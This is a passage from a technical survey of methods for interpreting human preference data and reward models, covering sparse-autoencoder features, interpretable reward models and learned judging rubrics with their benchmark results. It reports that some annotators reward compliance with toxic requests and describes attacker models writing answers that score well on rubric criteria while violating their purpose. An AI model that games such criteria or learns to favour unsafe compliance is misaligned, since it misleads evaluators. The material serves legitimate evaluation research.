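The training uses no labels or descriptions. If the texts that activate feature 3 are answers with emojis, someone can read them and name the feature "uses emojis". This method can find features that no researcher would have listed. However, training only rewards rebuilding the vectors accurately, so the dictionary favours whatever varies most in them. A quality that annotators care about may get no feature if it barely changes the vector.

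### Features inside trained models

Smith and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on a reward model's internal states and looked for the features that most affected its score. They could use some features with large effects to write text that raised the score of a bad answer, so these features described something the reward model used. A few others failed this test, and the features together did not account for all of the differences in reward.

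Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, studied language models already trained on feedback. They trained simple predictors, called probes, to use an autoencoder's features to estimate the feedback a text would have received. They compared these estimates with the true feedback to measure how well the model had learned it. To check the probes, they compared the features the probes relied on with those GPT-4 described as related to the feedback.

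Both studies examine a trained model. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead applied autoencoders to the annotators' choices.

### What a dataset can measure and what annotators prefer

Their method has five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the program subtracts one answer's vector from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns 32 features from these differences, with an average of four active per pair. Each value has a sign, which is positive if the first answer has more of the feature and negative if the second does. Every dataset gets its own dictionary.
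3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with very high values of a feature and describes what separates the two answers. It does this five times with different pairs.
4. A smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better, or neither. The program keeps the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values. It drops the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant.
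5. Logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature affects the annotators' choices.

The regression for feature j is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + βz_j + γ × difference in word count)

Controlling for word count keeps the features from capturing part of the preference for longer answers. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much a feature changes an answer's predicted chance of winning when length is held fixed.

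The first four steps don't use the labels. They find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways in which the two answers in a pair tend to differ. The fifth step finds expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer annotators choose. If the two answers in each pair always reflect the same values, whether secular or traditional, no number of annotators can reveal which values they prefer. So if tradition is missing from a list of extracted principles, annotators may not care about it, or they may never have had the chance to choose.

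The features found in a preference dataset depend heavily on how its answers are generated, as two of the datasets show. Annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the answer engages with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to make their values diverse. Its features concern content, such as budget or luxury recommendations, practical steps or advice about mindset. Developers can check which features a dataset's answers contain before paying for any labels.

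### How much of the choices the features predict

The researchers studied seven datasets: Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments from an updated version of SHP, PKU-SafeRLHF, and a mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

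On five of the datasets, they compared the features with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B and with a regression on the full embedding differences. They measured AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair won by the first answer above a random pair won by the second. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the features' gain over guessing as a fraction of the reward model's gain.

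| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | 32 features | Share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

On average, a few readable features capture 67% of what can be predicted about the choices, but the share varies widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, they predict the choices almost as well as a neural network. On HH-RLHF, they miss most of what can be predicted, so a list of principles drawn from them would summarize that dataset poorly.

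Much of the loss on HH-RLHF occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since the full embeddings capture only about half of the reward model's gain. The embeddings cover the answers without the prompt. Adding terms for the interaction between prompt and answer raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. Over all the datasets, adding the prompt changed the AUC by less than 0.01.

These shares are not fidelity, because the researchers didn't count how often the features and the reward model pick the same answer.

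A test on Community Alignment compared the features with reasons that annotators had written for some of their choices, which the method is not given. For 60.4% of 5,000 choices, a language model judged that the written reason matched at least one of the pair's four strongest features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features capture some of what annotators had in mind, but the 33.3% baseline suggests that many of the names are broad enough to fit a lot of reasons.

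Movva and colleagues also ran Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets and took each method's top ten rules per dataset. When they fitted each method's rules separately, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 rules were statistically significant predictors, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both sets in one regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF in the joint regression, with eight significant rules to the autoencoder's four. It tended to produce general principles and missed Chatbot Arena users' preference for headings and lists. Neither list was complete, since rules from both methods stayed significant in the joint regression.

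### Conflicting and unsafe preferences

Some of the largest and most interesting effects are as follows.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the user's request | −31% |
| Chatbot Arena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
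| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34% |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions | −8% |
| Community Alignment | uses prose instead of lists | −48% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7% |

Features from different dictionaries are hard to compare, so the researchers also picked a dozen general features and had a language model mark them on 10,000 pairs from each dataset. The effects of several features reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stresses harms raised the win rate on Reddit but lowered it on Community Alignment. Developers often mix such datasets to train one reward model, which then learns from contradictory labels. A constitution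 extracted from the mixture might omit these features, because opposite preferences can cancel out.

The preference against sustainability is the best example of an accurate but misleading rule. About 75% of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so they are unlikely to object to environmentalism as such. In the pairs the researchers read, someone asks for help with an outfit for a formal event or building a website, and one answer brings up the environment. Annotators probably disliked the digression. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to mark down sustainability in an answer about climate policy. For the same reason, the penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF may teach a model to sound confident when it shouldn't.

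A rule that is correct for a whole dataset can be wrong for many of its annotators. Community Alignment records who made each choice, and the effect of prose versus lists varied between people far more than the effect of any other feature. An estimated 18% of annotators prefer prose, although on average annotators strongly prefer lists. Adjusting this feature's weight for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, raised AUC on the remaining conversations by about 0.01.

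On Chatbot Arena, three of the five features with the largest effects are potentially unsafe. The pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature typically contain one answer that refuses a toxic or sexual request and one that complies, and users nearly always chose the one that complies. Users also disfavoured answers that avoid sexual descriptions (−14%), and this effect persisted among pairs without an explicit refusal.

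### Relabelling the data

Each feature has a value on each pair, so a developer can find the pairs behind an unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, then trained a reward model on the edited data. They tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model picks the best of several answers.

Without relabelling, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 reversed labels, it was right on 46.2%, still less than half. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. The gain of 37 percentage points on safety is good evidence that the feature, at its extreme values, picks out the pairs its name describes.

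Reversing the labels also changes what the dataset describes, because the new labels express the developers' view of safety. Rules extracted from them would no longer describe Chatbot Arena's users, and neither would rankings. When the researchers recomputed the Arena's scores with the 1,000 reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Reward models with an autoencoder inside

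Another approach builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that the readable features produce the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) do this with SARM, described in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They first train an autoencoder on the internal states halfway through a Llama 3 model, using general web text and only the last token of each sentence, which tends to summarise the sentence. They then discard the second half of the language model and attach a single layer of weights to the autoencoder's features. The reward is a weighted sum, as in a compositional preference model, but of learned features instead of marks.

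Training on 80,000 preference pairs updates the weights and the remaining layers of the language model, while the autoencoder's encoder stays fixed. GPT-4o then names features from text that activates them.

The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for an ordinary reward model of similar origin and 72.3 for GPT-4.1 as a judge. The smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2. Most of the lead over the ordinary reward model comes from one of the benchmark's six parts, which tests prompts with several equally good answers. Averaged over the other five parts, the lead falls from 1.8 points to about 0.7. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the autoencoder helps. These results are fairly good evidence that a readable final layer need not reduce accuracy in a large enough model.

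This weighted sum is hard to read. The largest version has about 65,000 features and uses up to 192 of them for each answer. The weights in the published examples are all below 0.001 in magnitude, so explaining one score would mean going through many small contributions. The feature names can also be doubtful. GPT-4o named one feature with a positive weight "ethical considerations", but one of its three example texts is the closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", so the weight may partly reward polite endings. Another feature with a positive weight, "calculations and programming", describes a topic that both answers to a mathematics question would share, so its contributions would mostly cancel out when the model compares them.

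The researchers also tested whether editing a feature changes the model's preferences. They found the feature most closely associated with safe answers, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2. The scores of correct answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while all other scores barely changed.

A larger weight has to change the score of any answer that activates the feature, so the informative part of this result is that the scores of other answers stayed the same. But the "other" group combines wrong answers to safety prompts with all answers to other kinds of prompts, so a rise in the scores of the wrong safety answers could go unnoticed. The test also reports only scores, so it doesn't show whether the edited model picks the safe answer more often. Gaebler and colleagues' test of edited weights was more demanding, because they trained language models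 on the edited reward and measured the resulting behaviour.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, aimed to train reward models with fewer resources. They took features from existing autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models and compared how often each was active on preferred and on rejected answers. They kept the 128 features that leaned most towards preferred answers and the 128 that leaned most towards rejected ones. A small network then scores an answer from 256 numbers, one per feature, which measure how far the model's internal state for that answer points in the feature's direction. The language model itself needs no training, so the method trains less than 1% as many parameters as an ordinary reward model.

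With roughly 1,000 labelled pairs per task, this method matched or beat most ordinary reward models on truthfulness and safety. Liu and colleagues then compared different inputs to the small network, using a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. The figures are accuracies on test pairs.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of the autoencoder's features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
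| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Selected feature directions (SparseRM) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The whole internal state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions did about as well as the autoencoder's feature strengths and came within three points of the selected directions. Using the language model's whole internal state without an autoencoder did as well as SparseRM or slightly better. Most of the accuracy evidently comes from that internal state, and almost any reasonable summary of the state is enough to capture it.

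The researchers argue that the autoencoder's advantage appears on new kinds of text. They used each reward model to filter pairs of answers written by a language model, then trained the language model on the remaining pairs. SparseRM led the version that uses the whole internal state by 1.2 points on SafeRLHF, 0.9 on red-teaming and 0.3 on TruthfulQA. The two safety tests have 1,000 examples each, so a single score has a standard error of more than one point, and the advantage may be real but is not established. SparseRM is also less readable than SARM because its score passes through a hidden layer of 512 units, so no single weight shows how much a feature affects the score.

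### Starting from reasons

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) names features before finding their directions in embedding space, whereas an autoencoder finds directions first. A language model writes reasons for choosing each of two options. It condenses thousands of such reasons into ten or fifteen dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends. For films, one dimension runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional". The language model then compares pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the comparisons into a score for every option. A regression then finds the direction in the embedding vectors that best predicts those scores.

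The result is a short list of named directions in the embedding. The program uses only these directions to learn what a person prefers. This should help because people make few choices, and two options can differ in thousands of ways. For example, a student probably didn't pick a university because its name comes earlier in the alphabet, but a model that treats all differences alike can't rule that out.

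Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the idea in two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people each judged 20 moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people each made 20 choices between films. Some participants only chose. Others also saw the inferences the program drew from each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and could keep each one, remove it, or move it to another level on a five-step scale. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the model hadn't seen. Each figure is based on about 150 people.

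| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named directions against random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing inferences, against named directions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Moving inferences on a scale, against named directions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The gain in the first row is large, but the baseline is weak because ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space carry little information. A tougher comparison uses principal components analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions along which the data vary most. The named directions predicted better than the same number of PCA directions on the dilemmas and about equally well on the films. They are also readable, which PCA directions usually aren't.

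Participants liked the edited profiles more than the originals in every condition. But among the film viewers who kept or removed inferences, the edited profiles predicted their choices no better than the originals. A person's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

The researchers also report how much of the variation between options the named directions capture.

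| Domain | Named directions | Share of variance captured | As a share of the most that any equally long list could capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% |
| Language-model answers | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% |

The third column, called coverage, measures how much of the variance in the embedding vectors lies along the named directions. It is not accuracy or the share of pairs on which a rule gives a verdict, and its calculation does not use the annotators' choices. If an annotator always picks the politer answer and politeness accounts for 1% of the variance, a list containing only "politeness" captures 1% of the variance but predicts every choice. A list of topics could capture most of the variance and predict nothing. On the dilemmas and films, PCA captured about twice as much variance as the named directions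 but predicted choices no better.

The fifteen best unnamed directions would capture about 43% of the variance in language-model answers, so the answers differ in large and systematic ways that the named dimensions do not capture. Many of these may be differences of topic, because the calculation pairs answers at random, including answers to different prompts. The named dimensions also overlap more than in the other domains, which is unsurprising because they include conciseness, efficiency, clarity, practicality and actionability. The researchers did not test whether the fifteen named dimensions predict people's choices between answers.

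### Simple baselines and doubtful names

The comparisons with random directions, PCA and whole internal states suggest that autoencoders add little to prediction but do seem to help with naming. Movva and colleagues ran their naming steps on features from two simpler sources and averaged the results over all seven datasets. They use a correlation to measure how well a name matches its feature and call it fidelity, though it doesn't compare a set of rules with a model.

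| Source of the 32 features | Average correlation between name and feature | Features whose names pass the test | Passing features that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Single embedding dimensions with the most variance | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| PCA | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The advice in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which two of the same researchers had written with other co-authors in 2025, fits these results. A developer who already suspects a bias towards length can measure it directly, while an autoencoder can reveal preferences the developer might not suspect, such as the one for compliance with toxic requests.

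But about 12 of every 32 features get no acceptable name, and the test for the others is lenient. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and even a correlation of 0.33 means the name accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the feature's values. The names are based on pairs where the feature has extreme values, so they may describe other pairs badly. The feature "refuses user's request" is active on 16% of Chatbot Arena pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. So in at least about 45% of the pairs where the feature is active, neither answer openly refuses.

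Names can also contradict each other. On Reddit, the feature "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29%, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10%. From the names alone, these look like the same principle, so the two features must differ in some way the names don't capture.

The list of features also depends on the dictionary size. With a dictionary of 32, Community Alignment yields 24 distinct features with acceptable names, and with 128 it yields 72. The larger dictionaries didn't predict choices any better, so 32 may be enough for prediction, but a dictionary that small misses some of the ways the answers differ.

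Movva and colleagues checked stability by rerunning the procedure on HH-RLHF, once with a different random seed and once with a different embedding model. They matched each feature to the most similar one in the other run and judged the matches to be close. Some are, such as two versions of "asks clarifying questions instead of answering", but others are not. With the new embedding model, a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action was matched to one about brief answers that lack detail, though one would become a principle about safety and the other a principle about length. This method always finds a match for each feature, even when the other run contains no real equivalent.

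The researchers treat a feature's name as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before relying on it. The sustainability feature's name was right, but only reading the pairs showed that annotators were objecting to off-topic answers.

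## Learned rubrics and how they hold up, 2025–2026

Inverse Constitutional AI produces a few short principles meant to describe a set of choices. From 2025, researchers increasingly tried to use readable criteria in place of a reward model. A reward model has to score every answer to every prompt, but a few ten-word principles leave many pairs undecided. The newer methods therefore produce rubrics, which are longer lists of criteria with concrete checks and sometimes weights. A judge model then applies the rubric to new answers. Some researchers reported that a judge using a rubric learned from a few dozen pairs beats a reward model trained on millions of pairs.

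### Auto-Rubric

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. Their method, Auto-Rubric, trains no model. It has five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model (Qwen3-32B) sees a prompt, two answers and the annotator's choice. It writes criteria that would rank the chosen answer first.
2. **Check and revise.** The model judges the same pair using only those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, it gets feedback on the failure and rewrites the criteria, up to ten times.
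3. **Select.** After every ten pairs, the program adds the new criteria to the ones it has kept so far, then picks a varied subset using a formula called the coding rate.
4. **Stop.** The program ends when two batches in a row add almost nothing new. On the dataset HelpSteer3, this happened after seven batches, or 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria.
5. **Organise.** A language model condenses the criteria into five headings with several concrete checks under each.

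The five headings from HelpSteer3 are factual accuracy and consistency, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity and structure, comprehensive coverage, and faithfulness to tone and context. A typical check under the first heading is whether the response flags uncertainty rather than guessing. The headings from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, are much the same, except that ethical responsibility replaces tone and context.

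Step 2 is less strict than it sounds, because the model that revises the criteria has the right answer and can keep adjusting the wording until it fits that one pair. On HelpSteer3, the criteria reproduced 86.1% of the labels at the first attempt and 95.8% after nine rounds of revision. On held-out pairs, each of the five finished headings gave a verdict on 72% to 98% of pairs, and those verdicts matched the label only 59% to 68% of the time.

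### What the coding rate measures

An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector. If E is the table with one vector per column, n is the number of criteria and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5, the coding rate is

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

EᵀE lists how similar each criterion is to every other one. Its determinant (det) measures roughly how much space the vectors span, which is larger when they point in different directions. Dividing by n shrinks each criterion's share as the list grows, so a new criterion has to add enough variety to make up for that.

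An invented example with vectors of length 1 shows the effect:

| Criteria in the set | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| One criterion | 0.805 |
| The same criterion twice | 0.805 |
| Two criteria with a similarity of 0.5 | 1.040 |
| Two unrelated criteria | 1.099 |
| Two unrelated criteria and a copy of one of them | 1.073 |
| Three unrelated criteria | 1.271 |

At each step, the program adds the criterion that raises the rate most. If two criteria are unrelated, adding a copy of either one lowers the rate, so the program can use a drop in the rate as its signal to stop.

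Auto-Rubric's formula uses only the wording of the criteria, so a quality that annotators care about counts the same as one they ignore if the two have equally distinct vectors. The labels matter only in steps 1 and 2, when the model writes criteria for a pair and checks them against that same pair. Auto-Rubric doesn't test the criteria on other pairs. Xie and colleagues criticise Inverse Constitutional AI for often lacking verification, but that method does test every principle on other pairs, and its results fell sharply without this step.

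Selecting criteria by coding rate still helps the judge. With Qwen3-32B as judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 75.6% without a rubric, 79.1% with criteria picked at random from the pool and 82.3% with criteria picked by coding rate. Random selection gave about half of the total gain over using no rubric.

### How much comes from the judge

The headline comparison uses a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, on the same benchmark. The table adds several results that put it in context.

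| Evaluator | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 74.37% |
| Qwen3-8B, general hand-written judging prompt | 78.93% |
| Qwen3-8B, principles from Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.73% |
| Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric from 70 pairs | 80.91% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, trained from Qwen3-8B | 78.20% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, trained from Llama 3.1 8B | 86.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rubric | 43.80% |
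| Llama 3.1 8B, same Auto-Rubric criteria | 45.36% |

With Qwen3-8B as judge, the rubric scores 80.91%, 6.5 points more than the model scores without it. A general prompt written without the 70 pairs adds 4.6 points, so the pairs themselves seem to add about two. The same rubric scores 45.36% with Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Most of the 80.91% therefore comes from Qwen3-8B's own ability to judge answers.

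In one example from Xie and colleagues, a programming task required a function that returns a pair of values, but one answer returned a list of numbers. The judge overlooked the error without the rubric but flagged it under "strict compliance with requirements" when given it. That criterion doesn't mention return types, so the rubric directed the judge's attention while the judge supplied the knowledge.

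The comparison with the trained reward model also needs qualifying. Xie and colleagues say their method needs about 370,000 times less data than Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million pairs. That figure counts only the pairs used to produce the rubric and leaves out Qwen3-8B's own training data. The judge also reasons about each comparison and uses a majority of ten votes, which requires far more compute than a single pass through a reward model. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 beats the rubric by more than five points. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B without a rubric (81.8%) already scored about the same as the Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2 (82.0%).

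The researchers ran Auto-Rubric five times on different samples of pairs. Each run produced a different rubric, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 varied by only about 0.4 points. This consistency is useful to a developer who wants a judge, but accuracy alone can't show what the annotators valued, because different rubrics can score alike. The published headings also contain no unflattering rule, such as a preference for longer answers, although such rules fit many preference datasets.

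### Three variations

AutoRule (Wang and Xiong, 2025) has a language model reason step by step about why one answer in a pair is better, then extracts rules from that written reasoning to use as criteria.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the shared list with a separate rubric for each pair of answers. A large model first analyses each answer, quoting the parts of the prompt and answer that support each judgement, and then writes a short rubric for the pair. A smaller model learns from 3,000 such examples to write rubrics for new pairs. The rubrics can be very specific, but no single list describes the dataset.

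One study was motivated by the amount of padding in existing rubrics. The researchers took a dataset in which most examples have at least seven criteria, deleted a few criteria at random and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy, initially 95.65%, changed by at most 0.42 points. They concluded that many criteria are redundant, but the result would look the same if the reward model made little use of any of the criteria and judged the answers directly.

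With rubrics from this method, an unmodified Qwen3-8B judge scored 86.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style. Xie and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same model with no rubric. The two teams used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that the rubrics helped this judge.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, brought back weights. They argue that language models tend to write criteria that describe good answers in general, such as clarity, when a judge needs criteria that separate two close candidates. Their program builds a bank of about 1,000 criteria from some 36,600 HelpSteer3 pairs. A small network picks the criteria that suit each prompt, and the judge compares the two answers on each one. The margin by which answer a beats answer b is

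F(x, a, b) = α₁(x)w₁z₁ + α₂(x)w₂z₂ + …

Here α(x) is the emphasis the network gives a criterion for prompt x, w is the criterion's fixed weight, and z is the judge's verdict, from −1.25 to 1.25. Suppose the network picks three criteria with emphases of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the verdicts are 1.25, −1.25 and −0.25. The margin is 1.25 − 0.375 − 0.025 = 0.85, so a wins. If the criteria counted equally, the verdicts would add up to −0.25 and b would win.

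After each round of training, the program looks for pairs it still gets wrong or only narrowly right. A language model writes a plausible but worse answer to the prompt in each pair, and the program derives new criteria from these hard cases.

The main test was RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen because surface features often mislead judges. It measured accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

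| What the judge uses | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.2% |
| A rubric it writes itself | 59.0% |
| Learned criteria, all selected criteria weighted equally | 64.3% |
| Learned criteria with learned weights | 82.8% |
| Rubrics written by people for each prompt | 83.1% |

Most of the gain disappears when the weights are removed, so the text of the criteria accounts for only a small part of this rubric's gain. The weights are at least readable numbers. The network that picks criteria for each prompt is tiny compared with a reward model, but it isn't readable.

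The learned rubrics are about as accurate as the human ones, but the two often choose differently. Both were right on 69.6% of pairs and both wrong on 3.7%, so they agreed on 73.3%, close to the 72% or so expected if their mistakes were independent. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, and the learned criteria ranked a well-structured list of suggestions above an answer that contained the revised text. Unlike the human rubric, the learned criteria didn't cover whether the answer did the task.

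On three general benchmarks, the same judge averaged 87.2% with the learned rubric and 87.0% without it. Sun and colleagues explain that the judge's overall impression already captures most of what these benchmarks test. Rubrics seem to help most on pairs where that impression is misleading.

### An audit of six sources

These teams each evaluated their own method in a different way. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested six sources of rubrics with the same procedure. One of the six is the paper's own method, which could bias the comparison, although the results don't favor it. The tests used four preference datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3 and a set of expert-level prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each method could learn from 1,000 pairs per dataset.

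The comparison included Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, Inverse Constitutional AI, CritiQ and AgentEval. CritiQ was designed to find criteria for data quality. AgentEval writes criteria from a task description without using preference pairs, which makes it a useful control because its criteria can't contain anything learned from the annotators.

The PReMISE method asks a language model for 5 to 15 criteria on which the answers in each pair differ. It then merges the criteria in several rounds, combining two only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. It keeps the resulting criteria that represent many of the original proposals, then picks 20 of them that differ from one another.

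The audit covers four properties:

- **Structure.** Three judge models check whether each criterion measures a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, can be assessed from the prompt and answer, is concrete enough to apply, and has a clear scope. The score is the number of checks passed, out of five.
- **Reliability.** The main measure is Krippendorff's α, which shows how far three different judge models agree on scores (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Roy and colleagues also count how often one judge changes its verdict between runs, and how much scores change when they paraphrase a criterion.
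- **Preference fit.** This includes how accurately judges predict held-out choices when they have the rubric, and applicability, the average share of criteria that are relevant to a prompt.
- **Resistance to gaming.** A language model writes answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The exploit rate is the share of attempts that get at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirms as violations.

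Accuracy in the table is an average over three judges, two ways of prompting them and four datasets. Applicability comes from UltraFeedback only.

| Source | Criteria (average) | Structure | Agreement between judges (α) | Exploit rate | Applicability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 2.8 | 3.44 | 0.56 | 51.7% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 3.94 | 0.32 | 29.7% | 3.0% | 68.7% |
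| AutoRule | 26.2 | 2.12 | 0.51 | 50.2% | 40.3% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 4.40 | 0.36 | 43.9% | 75.3% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 4.0 | 3.38 | 0.58 | 33.0% | 82.4% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, as discovered | 20.0 | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46.4% | 57.7% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 20.0 | 3.83 | 0.50 | 43.2% | 34.0% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, after rewriting | 18.0 | 4.39 | 0.52 | 36.0% | 57.7% | 64.9% |

No source is best on all four properties. Agreement between judges is a poor guide to the other properties, since several judges can misread a vague rule in the same way. Judges agreed fairly well when they applied the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, but those principles were the easiest to exploit.

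A long list of criteria doesn't necessarily measure many things. If 20 criteria all reward polished writing, their scores rise and fall together. Roy and colleagues estimate the number of independent directions in the scores on UltraFeedback. They find 18 for AutoRule's 25 criteria, 15 for the 20 that PReMISE discovered, and 10 for Auto-Rubric's 20. AutoRule's criteria are the most varied but also the worst formed.

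### Accuracy with and without a rubric

Auto-Rubric has the highest accuracy, even though on average only 0.6 of its 20 criteria apply to an UltraFeedback prompt. The judge must have decided many UltraFeedback pairs without any applicable criterion.

This isn't directly comparable with the coverage of 72% to 98% that Xie and colleagues report, although the two look inconsistent. Xie and colleagues measured how often a heading leads the judge to prefer one of the answers, whereas the audit measured whether a criterion is relevant to the prompt. The criteria probably differ too. Roy and colleagues describe the audit's 20 criteria per dataset as extremely narrow and tied to particular prompts, unlike the five broad headings of the published rubric, so the audit's criteria may come from before the organising step.

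The audit also ran the judges without any rubric. In one of the six combinations of judge and prompt, DeepSeek-V3 often did not answer in the required format, so its no-rubric baseline is unusable. In the other five, average accuracy was 68.7% with no rubric, 68.7% with Auto-Rubric, 68.5% with PReMISE after selection and 68.2% with AgentEval. A single result on 3,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The audit therefore offers no evidence that any of these rubrics helps judges predict the annotators' choices. AgentEval's criteria, which use no preference data, do about as well as the learned ones.

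PReMISE's first version made the judges less accurate than they were with no rubric. It favours criteria that often distinguish the two answers, even if they don't predict which one is preferred. Answers often differ in length, for example, but the longer one may win only half of the comparisons. A selection step scores both answers in each pair and drops a criterion unless the chosen answer scores higher on it often enough. This raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, roughly the same as with no rubric.

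Most of the improvement came from UltraFeedback. With DeepSeek-V3 reading the whole rubric and giving one verdict, selection raised accuracy on that dataset from 73.4% to 82.7%, compared with 82.0% with no rubric. Gains on the other three datasets were between 1.0 and 1.8 points. The selection step works much like the testing step in Inverse Constitutional AI. It also makes the rubric narrower, and applicability on UltraFeedback fell from 57.7% to 34.0%.

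### How explicit criteria get gamed

Anyone who wants a high score can read the criteria in a readable rubric, a weakness that an opaque score lacks. In the audit, the attacking model saw the text of each criterion and made 500 attempts to exploit it.

One of the PReMISE criteria requires an answer to derive its claims from reported evidence or established mechanisms. An attacker can write an answer full of citations and technical vocabulary whose claims are unsupported. Because the criterion is concrete, a judge can apply it easily, but an attacker can also see exactly what to imitate. Roy and colleagues argue that this is why their criteria had a higher exploit rate than AgentEval's vaguer ones. Auto-Rubric's 29.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a criterion relevant to 3% of prompts is hard to exploit mainly by being of little use to the judge.

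The rewriting step is meant to close these loopholes. A language model is given cases in which a criterion gave a bad answer a high score, and picks from a fixed set of seven kinds of edit. It can limit a criterion to prompts where it is relevant, split a criterion that mixes several qualities, or replace an abstract phrase with something observable. It can also add an explicit exclusion, such as a clause in a criterion for well-organised answers against rewarding bullet points and headings that add no meaning. Another edit caps the score, so that an answer with a clearly false claim can get at most two points out of five for accuracy. The program keeps a new version only if it lowers the exploit rate on held-out cases without making the judges less reliable on them.

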